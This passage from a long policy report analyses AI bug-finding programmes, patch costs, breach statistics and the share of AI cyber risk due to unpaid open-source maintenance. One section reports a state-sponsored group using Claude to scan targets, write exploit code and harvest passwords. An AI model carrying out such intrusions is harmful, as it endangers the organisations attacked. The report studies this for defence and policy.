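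VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity has found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and most CVEs are published when a patch is released. (He knows of attacks on only two of the 442.) His article divides 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which is even more misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

The glossary defines a duplicate as the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings, and puts flaws that were already known under "withdrawn". Garrity therefore also seems to misread the duplicates when he takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic was holding them back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds that the ledger used a different label in August, so the jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 is partly due to a change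 in labeling.

The correct definition supports another of his complaints, that Glasswing burdens maintainers. Anthropic admits that many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings, so some maintainers must have received reports of the same flaw more than once. In early October, it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. By November the dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

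He is also right to be wary of the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic calls true positives. Only 17% of the candidates had been reviewed, and they are not a random sample, because Anthropic says it prioritises serious flaws. The true positives also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Claude's severity ratings are another weak point. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

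VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a stake in the argument. The fairest single figure is probably 12%, the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched. That is about 20 times the 0.6% derived from VulnCheck's numbers, but most reported flaws remain unpatched.

### Firefox and other software with paid engineers

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard together patched only slightly more than twice that number in over six months. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, Pesoli and colleagues report. Counting flaws from all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April.

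Mozilla could do this because it already had a system for handling bugs in bulk. Its engineers connected the model to their existing fuzz testing, ran the tests in parallel on many temporary machines and filtered out flaws they already knew about. They then confirmed the rest, tested the patches and put them into the release. A volunteer project would have to do much of this by hand.

Companies that search their own code report similar speed. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product Claude Security, business customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

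These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of pay. A company fixing its own code can choose which findings to count, and an internal "issue" may be as small as a wrong setting. It also doesn't need to coordinate with outsiders. Anthropic attributes its customers' faster patching largely to their owning the code, whereas open source fixes usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure. A grant would remove the shortage of paid time but not the need to coordinate. Firefox is open source too, though, so publishing the code doesn't by itself make repairs slow.

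### Reports that maintainers can use

cURL, Daniel Stenberg's component for transferring data, shows how much work a poor set of reports can create. In May, Stenberg received five findings from Mythos described as confirmed. After hours of checking he was left with one vulnerability of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was a bug with no security consequences.

A later batch did no better. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes as published, he had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19, while nine still awaited assessment. About a quarter of the assessed reports were therefore real. Since 26 October, cURL has required people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, because the private process could not handle an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

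cURL is an unusually hard target, since people have searched its code thoroughly for years. Elsewhere the same programme has found grave flaws. One in wolfSSL, an encryption component used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. VulnCheck also links the cURL batch to Anthropic's new scanning service, which sends findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws. For a project with a backlog, free scanning could make things worse.

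GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, and its parent company Microsoft ran a pilot called Codename MDASH that cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. A Microsoft model scanned the code and a GitHub team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced each flaw and worked out how to fix it, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

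By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. If the other 41 fixes are already in the projects' public code, attackers can study them before most users can install them.

The checking took about two days per project, or roughly an hour per report if that means one person's time and seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project. It saved maintainers far more time than it took. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing component, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, if the model produced 3,000 raw findings, the six projects would have needed 1,500 to 3,000 hours just to read them.

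A fix rate of 56% is much higher than Glasswing's 12%, but GitHub had already funded all six projects through its security programme, so they may have had more capacity than most. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small search for flaws, checks every finding before reporting it, and says that 15 open source projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

Volume alone doesn't explain these differences. Anthropic sent an average of 7.5 reports per project, KIberblick eight and the pilot more than 16. Anthropic may have sent hundreds of reports to a few projects, which an average wouldn't show, but the quality of the reports probably matters a lot too. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's reports had not gone through outside review. Some of the unfixed flaws might therefore get fixed if finders did more of the work, even if nobody paid the maintainers.

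### What each repair costs

Pesoli and colleagues set out a cost model that shows where the money goes. They divide the total into five parts: generating candidates, checking them, proving that a real flaw matters, preparing a patch with tests, and the maintainers' work of reviewing and releasing it. Leaving out the proof of impact, as they do when they calculate the cost of an accepted fix, gives

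cost per fix = (G + Nc) / (pN) + r + t,

where G is the cost of generating N candidates, c the cost of checking each one, p the share that are real, r the cost of preparing a patch and t the cost of reviewing and releasing it. Every false candidate costs c and produces nothing, so a low p makes each fix expensive.

Suppose a model finds 1,000 possible flaws for $20,000. Checking them costs $200,000 and shows that 200 are real. Patching those 200 costs $160,000, and reviewing and releasing the patches costs $120,000. The total is $500,000, or $2,500 per fix. Finding the possible flaws accounts for 4% of the total, checking them for 40%, patching for 32%, and review and release for 24%.

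Some of these numbers are based on experience. An early Mythos campaign of 1,000 runs cost Anthropic less than $20,000 in computing, though it produced only "several dozen" findings. When an older Claude model searched Firefox, Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 reports, about 20%. Two hours of checking at $100 an hour is within the range that Pesoli and colleagues use in their illustration. The eight hours for patching and six for review, at the same wage, are assumptions.

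The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per fix | Share spent on review and release |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $2,500 | 24% |
| Generating candidates costs nothing | $2,400 | 25% |
| 94% of candidates are real | $1,634 | 37% |
| AI prepares the patches at no cost | $1,700 | 35% |
| The same, but each patch takes ten hours to review and release instead of six | $2,100 | 48% |
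| AI checks candidates and prepares patches at no cost | $700 | 86% |

Cheaper searching hardly matters. More accurate searching helps a good deal, because it removes most of the wasted checking.

How the work is divided matters even more to a volunteer with only five hours a week to spare. If a company sends her unchecked reports of possible flaws, she must check, patch and review them herself. That takes 24 hours per fix, so she would finish one about every five weeks. If the company checks the reports and supplies good patches, each fix takes her only six hours, and she would finish nearly one a week. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want the organisation that finds a flaw to pay for everything up to the maintainer's review. They propose measuring flaw-finding programmes by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

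The accounting model leaves out the harm done while a flaw stays unfixed. If a serious flaw waits six months for a fix because its report sat behind 40 false ones, and an attacker finds it in that time, it costs users far more than $2,500.

### The bill for the backlog

In May, Anthropic published figures that allow a rough estimate of the total patching needed. Mythos had rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094, or 62.4%, were real and serious. At that rate, the full set would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic also said that such flaws take two weeks to patch on average.

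If that means two weeks of one person's labour, 3,900 flaws would take 7,800 weeks of work. At 48 working weeks a year, that is about 160 person-years, which would cost about $33 million at $200,000 per person-year.

But Anthropic doesn't say whether the two weeks are working time or calendar time. Calendar time seems more likely, since a company that reports flaws can see when a patch appears but not how many hours the maintainer spent on it. If so, the average probably covers only the flaws already patched, which by then were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, and the rest will take longer.

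In the worked example, each flaw takes two hours to check, eight to patch, and six to review and release. That is 16 hours, or two working days instead of ten, which lowers the total to about 33 person-years and $6.5 million. Difficult repairs like PHP's would take far more than two days each, so the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

Both are out of date, because the number of candidates has grown by 65% since May. If the number of serious flaws grew at the same rate, there would be about 6,400, and the bill would be between $11 million and $54 million. Duplicates and flaws already patched would reduce the bill, while flaws found by other companies' models would add to it.

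Even $54 million is less than 1% of the estimated $7.7 billion that organisations spend on open source each year. Spending the $54 million well would be harder than raising it, because the original 3,900 flaws are spread over more than 1,000 projects. An average project needs only about eight days of work by the lower estimate, and an engineer hired from outside could easily take longer than that to learn the code. Paying existing maintainers for extra hours would avoid this problem, if they can take time away from their other jobs.

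Repairs are also becoming more urgent. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. Anthropic expects other people's models to find the same flaws sooner and says this rediscovery is already increasing. It also disclosed that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. If patches keep arriving at about 20 a week, many flaws will become public under the new deadlines before anyone has fixed them. Anthropic says it will agree on separate timelines for flaws that cannot be fixed that quickly.

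### If AI writes the patches

The estimates above assume that people do most of the work, but Sandra Joyce of Google expects AI agents to take it over. Anthropic already sends a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where it can. The 2,100 fixes by its business customers suggest that this works well when the owner of the code can approve the change. SecurityWeek notes that a person must still approve each of these fixes before it goes into use.

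In open source, better models have not yet visibly sped up repairs. The number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard grew no faster in the autumn than in early summer, although models had improved and more flaws were waiting to be fixed. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that writing patches was the main obstacle. It would be stronger if the dashboard showed which reports came with a patch and whether the maintainer used it.

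Pesoli and colleagues explain why review remains slow. A maintainer can check one patch for side effects by hand, but with a hundred patches she may no longer understand her own program. They suggest that each patch come with a test, a description of what it changes and a warning about what it might break. That would shorten the review, but she would still have to decide whether to trust the description.

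The GitHub and Microsoft pilot comes closest to testing this, since its reports included suggested fixes. By mid-November maintainers had fixed 56% of the flaws. They may have written some of the patches themselves, so the share of suggested fixes they accepted is at most 56%. Seven paid researchers had checked the suggestions first, so the result doesn't show how maintainers would treat patches straight from a model.

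In the worked example, free AI patches reduce the cost of a fix from $2,500 to $1,700, or to $2,100 if reviewers need longer to understand code they didn't write. The cost falls to $700 only if AI can also check its own candidates reliably. That seems achievable for some software, given Anthropic's 94.2%, but not for cURL, given Stenberg's rejections. Once checking and patching are nearly free, most of the remaining cost is the maintainers' own time, including the time they spend preparing releases. In the pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes were still waiting for a release.

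## How human and AI intruders get in

A slow repair does harm only if an intruder uses the flaw before the patch arrives. Intruders can also get in by buying a stolen password or deceiving a help desk over the phone. Better maintenance could therefore prevent at most the break-ins that involve an exploit, which are about a third of the total in the newest data.

### Exploits, passwords and phone calls

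The telecommunications company Verizon and Google's incident response firm Mandiant publish the most quoted figures on how intruders get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers investigations during 2025. Pesoli and colleagues give most of the figures from the previous editions.

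| How the intruder first got in | Verizon, 2025 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition | Mandiant, 2025 edition | Mandiant, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 20% | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 22% | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| Live deception, often by phone | Not separate | 6% | Not separate | 11% |

The 2025 editions differed on exploits mainly because the two companies see different crimes. Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers and police forces, and counts only incidents in which data reached an outsider. Mandiant counts intrusions it investigated itself, and excludes from its percentages those where it couldn't identify the way in. Ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's newest breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's newest investigations. Organisations that hire Mandiant have probably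 faced more skilled intruders than the average victim in Verizon's data.

Verizon's and Mandiant's figures for exploits are now almost equal, but Verizon's rise from 20% to 31% may overstate the change, since Mandiant's figure hardly moved. Verizon has begun collecting data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, so a gang that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to Verizon's exploit count. The fall in Verizon's figure for stolen credentials is also partly due to a new category for live deception, without which the figure would have been 16% instead of 13%.

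Credentials also matter after the first step. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches and exploits in 32%. These shares overlap because many intrusions need both. Exploits began 38% of breaches in manufacturing but 20% in healthcare, so the clinic with the photo component has somewhat less to gain from better patches than a factory does.

### Commercial products and open source

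The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in commercial products: SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Attackers probably first used all three as zero-days. SAP, Oracle and Microsoft employ the people who write their patches, so paying volunteers would not have produced these patches any sooner.

Paid engineers can also be slow to fix flaws. Verizon obtained data on flaws that companies with well-developed testing had found in their own code. For the three most common types, the companies typically needed six to seven months to fix half of the flaws. Attackers may have been unable to reach many of them, so the delay was less reckless than it sounds.

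The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The list gives a vendor and product for each flaw but doesn't sort them into open source and commercial. It is also selective, because the agency concentrates on flaws that matter to federal departments. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the agency added 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck found first evidence of attacks on 884.

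Garrity sorted the 884 flaws by technology. Network edge devices, such as firewalls, came first, followed by content management systems, which run websites, and then open source software. This ranking understates the role of open source, because WordPress is itself open source and its plugins account for most of the exploited flaws in content management systems. Content management systems grew to a third of the 495 newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which covers January to June. Firewalls may also contain open source components, and flaws in those components would still be listed under the firewall maker's name.

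VulnCheck links some of the growth in WordPress flaws to better record-keeping, after three security firms began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. Counting flaws also gives one in a plugin with a thousand users the same weight as one in SharePoint. Open source probably accounted for more than a third of exploited flaws in early 2026, but nobody has shown that it accounts for a similar share of break-ins.

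Verizon reports that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30%, but this is not a measure of open source risk because it includes break-ins at cloud companies and flaws in any supplier's product. Some attacks on open source need no vulnerability in the code. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript components, stealing developers' credentials. No late patch was involved, though better-paid maintainers might have protected their accounts more carefully.

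### Before or after the patch

Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, 48% of them in technology made for businesses, according to Pesoli and colleagues. VulnCheck's data contain 256 flaws that attackers used on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. VulnCheck's count is larger partly because a patch can come out before the CVE entry, and Garrity warns that not all of the 256 are zero-days. If the two counts cover roughly the same attacks, zero-days made up between 10% and 29% of the flaws that attackers newly exploited in 2025.

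The flaws that ransomware gangs exploit are an exception. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware first became known through zero-day attacks.

Even a zero-day usually causes some of its damage after the patch is released. Google tracked at least four groups that probably used the SAP flaw before the April 2025 patch and six more that used it afterwards. At least two groups exploited SharePoint before the patch and three after. Releasing the patches sooner would have helped against the early groups, and installing them sooner would have helped against the later ones. However, the number of victims matters more than the number of groups, because one early group can steal from many companies.

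The table shows how long after publication of the CVE entry the first known attack came. The percentages are calculated from VulnCheck's counts.

| Time from publication to first known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

VulnCheck's conclusion that attackers are getting faster is stronger than the table supports. The median time it reports fell from 120 days to 80, largely because fewer of the flaws counted were more than a year old. Attackers used 38% of the flaws within a month in 2025 and 39% in early 2026, almost the same share. The share attacked by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29%, then fell to 23.4%.

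Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found a sharper change among newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 to 10. It confirmed attacks on 146 of these in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Attackers may be giving serious flaws more attention, even though the timing across all flaws is stable.

So far, attackers have not kept up with the people who find flaws. The number of new CVE entries grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. Attackers may have limited time, or most of the new flaws may be of little use to them. Evidence of attacks may also lag, since 61% of the flaws in the 2026 data had been public for more than a month before anyone recorded an attack.

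### How long patches wait

Verizon's data from more than 13,000 organisations covers flaws on the US government's list, which every security team has reason to fix first. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix them rose from 32 days to 43.

Neglect only partly explains why flaws stay open, because organisations also have more of them to deal with. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11 the year before. A separate dataset, which counts each listed flaw once for every machine it is found on, grew from 69 million records in 2022 to 527 million in 2025, while the number of organisations hardly changed. Of the 2025 records, 35% were still open after four weeks, up from 27% in 2024.

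In every year of the study, between 60% and 70% of the flaws were still open after seven days, regardless of how mature the organisation was. Verizon suggests there may be a practical limit to how fast organisations can patch. If so, an organisation that receives twice as many urgent patches won't install them all twice as fast, and some of the benefit of funding upstream maintenance will be lost while patches wait to be installed. Funding would still help if it produced patches before anyone knew how to attack the flaw, because routine updates could then deliver them in time.

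Old flaws stay useful to attackers for years. Of the flaws on the government's list, 991 showed signs of attack over a recent twelve-month period. Attackers tried to exploit nearly half of these almost every day, and 80% of that group had CVE numbers from before 2024. Many of these attempts must fail, because automated scanners try old exploits on everything, but they take the attacker almost no effort.

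Some equipment can't get patches. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 end-of-life wireless modems with a management page open to the internet. Mining companies and utilities use these modems to connect remote sensors, and attackers use them to hide where their traffic comes from. The wide measure of deferred maintenance would include replacing them, just as it includes moving a website off an abandoned version of PHP.

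### Why slow organisations have escaped so far

Many organisations leave known flaws open, yet fewer suffer for it than might be expected. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled criminals. Choosing a target, adapting an exploit and moving through an unfamiliar network have all required a trained person, and many people with that training can earn a good living legally. The risk of prison deters others. There are therefore more vulnerable companies than attackers can attack, and a company with weak defences and little worth stealing has had a fair chance of being left alone.

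Murphy and Stone call these companies "trailing-edge organizations" and expect AI to expose them in two ways. It makes each additional attack cheaper, so a small clinic becomes worth attacking. It also lets attackers build exploits sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough to make a slow company safe.

The second effect begins with the patch, which an attacker can use to find the flaw. The attacker must then write an exploit that works reliably against real servers. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart in which professionals took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. AI can do much of the reading, coding and testing. In the PHP case, one team had a working exploit in less than a day.

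Suppose the time from patch to exploit falls from 21 days to one. An organisation that installs patches after 14 days used to be safe from attackers who build exploits from the patch, but is now exposed for 13 days. For an organisation that takes 43 days to patch, Verizon's median, exposure rises from 22 days to 42. For one that takes a year, it rises only from 344 days to 364. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to organisations that patch fairly promptly. For the slowest ones, Murphy and Stone's argument depends much more on attacks becoming cheaper.

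Their paper appeared in August 2025, and the data since then only partly support it. A wave of faster exploits should have raised the share of flaws attacked within a month, but that share stayed flat through June 2026. VulnCheck did find 16.5% more exploits in 2025 for flaws published that year. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. The most capable models became available only during 2026, so the second half of the year will be a better test.

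### Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025, Anthropic described the first well-documented case of an AI carrying out much of a cyberattack. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude searched the targets' systems for flaws, wrote exploit code and collected passwords, while people made a handful of decisions. Verizon calls the case a "watershed moment" for many security practitioners. But Anthropic did not name the flaws or the products, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the break-ins exploited a flaw that nobody was paid to fix.

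Such cases were rare in 2025. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. It rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks. The typical attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, nearly all of them well known.

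The same data give a rough idea of how attackers using AI hope to get in. Of the entry techniques they asked AI about, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The second figure is close to the share of breaches that begin with an exploit, but this may be a coincidence, because these were requests for help and many may not have led to a breach. Phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data hasn't grown despite this help, so AI may be improving the English in phishing messages without making employees more likely to fall for them.

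The AI models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 mostly reused exposed credentials. This fits Pesoli and colleagues' argument that attackers switch between routes and take whichever requires the least effort. An AI attacker has no reason to build an exploit if it can find a password in a public file. If maintainers repaired every open source flaw, some of the intruders who now use those flaws would get in another way, so the number of break-ins would fall by less than the number of exploits.

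AI products are also becoming targets. VulnCheck recorded 28 newly exploited flaws in them in early 2026, and many of these products are open source. On VulnCheck's decoy servers, attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. Young projects like Langflow may well have more users than their maintainers can support, but a record of an attack doesn't show whether the patch was late.

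A break-in can involve AI even when the attackers are human. Suppose thieves spend months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, use sham job interviews to reach its staff, and then hijack an AI tool that the exchange runs. Better funding for software maintainers wouldn't stop the sham interviews. If the hijacking relied on a flaw in the tool, the exchange would be responsible for fixing it, unless the flaw was in an open source component.

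### Few of the flaws that AI finds have led to attacks

By November 2026, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. A wider count in VulnCheck's mid-year report found attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. The overall ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries was about the same, at 1.4%. At that ratio, about six of Anthropic's 442 CVEs would have been attacked rather than two, but the numbers are small and many of the flaws are recent.

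This is evidence against the more alarming forecasts. If AI were mainly finding flaws that criminals badly want, we would expect attackers to have used more of the 442 by now. VulnCheck concludes that the effect so far has been "real but modest".

The figures are weaker evidence about unpaid fixes, because most CVE entries appear when a patch does. The 442 are mostly flaws that a friendly researcher found and somebody repaired, and successful disclosure would produce a low rate of attacks on them. The count mostly excludes the thousands of reported flaws in Glasswing's records that still have no known patch, as well as any flaws that attackers have found with their own AI models and kept secret. A fairer test would follow flaws from the day they were reported and compare attacks on those that maintainers fixed quickly with attacks on those that stayed unpatched longer.

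### What incident data leave out

The breach figures cover only intrusions that somebody noticed. In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations discovered the intrusion themselves. Outsiders such as the police told another 34%, and the remaining 14% heard from the attacker, usually in a ransom note. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Some intruders stayed for years. Spies who are never caught are missing from the data, and they may use zero-days more often than ordinary criminals do.

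A victim may discover a break-in but not how the intruder got in, because the logs may have expired or the intruder may have deleted them. Mandiant's 32% figure for exploits covers only cases with a known entry route, so if exploits leave fewer traces than phone calls, the true share is higher. Another 10% of those cases began with access gained by an earlier intruder, which hides how the first one got in. Mandiant also counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, which would exclude attacks on neglected components whose flaws nobody has catalogued.

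None of these datasets records why a patch was late or missing. An investigator can establish that the clinic's server was running a vulnerable photo component, and perhaps that no patch existed on the day of the attack. To attribute the missing patch to a lack of funding, she would also need to know when the maintainers first heard of the flaw and what they were doing between then and the attack. PHP's developers published that history after their emergency, but few projects do.

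Counting breaches also gives a stolen customer list the same weight as a national emergency. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks, affected about 5,000 organisations and cost an estimated £1.9 billion. That is more than the total cost of 22,000 breaches at a hypothetical £80,000 each. An entry method used in a third of breaches may therefore account for much more or less than a third of the losses, depending on how intruders got in during the few most expensive attacks.

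The expected cost of attacks is hardest to estimate for shared software components. A flaw in one could let an attacker into thousands of organisations on the same day. Most years have no such attack, and an estimate based on one of those years would put the expected cost at zero.

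## Estimating the share of AI cyber risk that comes from unpaid fixes

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much AI cyber risk comes from unpaid fixes. *The Code the World Depends On* (2024) cites the nearest figure, from a 2023 survey in which 10% of organisations had suffered a breach through open source vulnerabilities in the previous twelve months. That figure counts organisations rather than breaches, presumably includes breaches through many flaws whose patches had been available for years, and predates capable AI attackers. A rough estimate is still possible by combining the few available measurements with guesses.

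### What the share means

Epidemiologists call the share of disease attributable to a risk factor the population attributable fraction, and they estimate it by comparing actual exposure with some other level. For tobacco, that level is often zero, according to *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*. For software, the comparison is with a world in which every widely used component has enough paid labour to repair its flaws promptly. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* applies the comparison to individual patients, considering whether each would have fallen ill if somebody had changed the risk factor. The equivalent question for software is whether a particular intrusion would have happened if the maintainers had been paid.

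A break-in with two necessary causes counts towards both shares. Suppose attackers break into 100 clinics through the photo component. In 20 cases only a faster patch would have stopped them, in 40 only faster installation, and in the other 40 either would have been enough. The share for late patches is 60% and the share for late installation is 80%, which add up to 140%, but a government that paid for both remedies would prevent only 100 break-ins.

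One solution is to report the three groups separately, as 20%, 40% and 40%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for diseases, with weights that add up to 100%. Another solution is to remove the causes one at a time. If faster patches come first, they get credit for 60 break-ins and faster installation gets credit for the remaining 40. In the opposite order, installation gets 80 and patches get 20. The shares add up to 100% either way, but they depend on the order the analyst chose.

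### Four inputs

The narrow share, which counts only unpaid fixes upstream, is the product of four fractions:

share = (AI intrusions that use a vulnerability) × (of these, in thinly funded components) × (of these, with no timely patch) × (of these, fixable in time with paid labour).

A patch is timely if a reasonably prompt user could have installed it before the attack. The first two columns of numbers in the table are illustrative, and the third uses measured values where they exist.

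| Input | Low illustration | High illustration | Current estimate | Basis of the current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a vulnerability | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.31 | Measured for all breaches, assumed for AI intrusions |
| In a thinly funded component | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Measured share of attacked flaws in open source and website software (0.33), times an assumed 0.6 |
| No timely patch | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.29 | Measured for all attacked flaws, assumed for this group |
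| Fixable in time with paid labour | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| **Share** | **1.5%** | **14%** | **0.9%** | |

The first input, the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit, comes from Verizon's breach data and varies a lot by target. It is 34% in education and 22% in finance, while SecurityWeek reports that exploits began only 6% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated. Nearly all of these intruders were people. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Most used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. Few of the accounts were AI attackers in the sense used here, so nobody knows how often AI attackers will rely on exploits.

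For the second input, Garrity classified 129 of the 884 flaws that attackers first used in 2025 as open source software and 163 as content management systems, or 33% in total. Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review* puts a similar share, about a quarter of the 100 most-targeted flaws, in widely used frameworks and libraries. Some of these projects, such as React, have paid staff, and the assumption that 60% are thinly funded is a guess. The true share could also be higher, because firewalls and other products contain hidden open source components. Outsiders can rarely check for these, since only 22.2% of the companies examined in *The Code the World Depends On* publish a list of the open source packages they use.

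The third input is the share of flaws that attackers used by the day the CVE entry appeared. It fell to 23% in early 2026, which would lower the estimate to 0.7%. If even users who patch promptly need a month to install a patch, the right figure for 2025 is 38%, and the estimate rises to 1.2%. A bigger problem is that these percentages are shares of flaws, not intrusions. If attackers use a flaw against 10 victims before its patch is released and 90 long afterwards, it counts fully as a flaw without a timely patch, though only a tenth of the intrusions happened before the patch.

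No data exist for the fourth input, but the AI bug-finding programmes offer a loose comparison. Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws reported under Glasswing and 56% of those in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, where paid researchers prepared the reports. If better support accounts for the whole difference, it led to the repair of half the flaws that would otherwise have stayed open. But the programmes differ in many other ways, and the comparison covers only reported flaws. If only an attacker knows about a flaw, a paid team would have to find it before fixing it.

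Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The high illustration is almost ten times the low one, although no single input is more than twice as large. The highest inputs with some measurement behind them are 0.38 for exploits (Verizon's figure for manufacturing), 0.33 for the component (if all open source projects are thinly funded), and 0.38 for the missing patch. With these inputs, the share would be only 3.8% even if paid labour could fix 80% of the flaws in time.

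The share would therefore reach 14% only if AI attackers, unlike the intruders in today's data, used exploits in most of their intrusions and usually attacked before a patch was available. This could happen if they find software flaws themselves, which the best models can now do. On present evidence, though, the narrow share of incidents is probably closer to 1% than to 14%.

In the free-riding example, underinvestment accounted for 95% of the increase in risk, but that was a share of the failures of one shared component. The estimate of about 1% is a share of all intrusions, most of which don't involve such a component.

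### Adding skipped updates and end-of-life systems

The wide measure also covers updates that owners skipped and old systems they never replaced, in commercial products as well as open source. Of the flaws attackers first used in 2025, 62% had already been public for more than a month. If all of these had a patch or a supported newer version, and installing it promptly would have prevented 80% of the intrusions that used them, then owners' delays account for 0.31 × 0.62 × 0.8, or about 15% of intrusions. Adding the 0.9% for unpaid fixes gives a wide share of about 16%.

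Respondents to a survey covered by LinuxInsider linked 61.4% of incidents to patches that were available but not applied, which is consistent with the 62%. Many owners would have had to replace equipment as well as install updates. According to Cisco's *Modernizing U.S. Critical Infrastructure for the AI Era*, nearly 40% of the 100 most-targeted flaws in 2025 affected end-of-life devices. If 40% of the intrusions due to owners' delays involved such devices, counting only unpaid fixes and skipped updates gives about 10%, and including end-of-life systems adds the other six points.

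Moving from the narrow to the wide measure therefore raises the current estimate about eighteenfold. In the high illustration, it raises the estimate only about 2.4-fold, from 14% to 34%. That illustration assumes that 60% of all exploited flaws lack a timely patch, so owners can prevent at most the other 40%. The more often AI attackers exploit flaws before a patch exists, the more of the preventable risk depends on maintainers.

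People can easily confuse the two measures, as the most-attacked flaws of 2025 show. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review* ranks React2Shell first, followed by a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing PHP programs, and Log4Shell. Most of the 2025 attacks on these flaws would count towards the wide measure only, because React had paid staff and the other two flaws had been public for years. People could mistakenly attribute the attacks to underfunding because all three flaws are in open source components.

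### Incidents and losses

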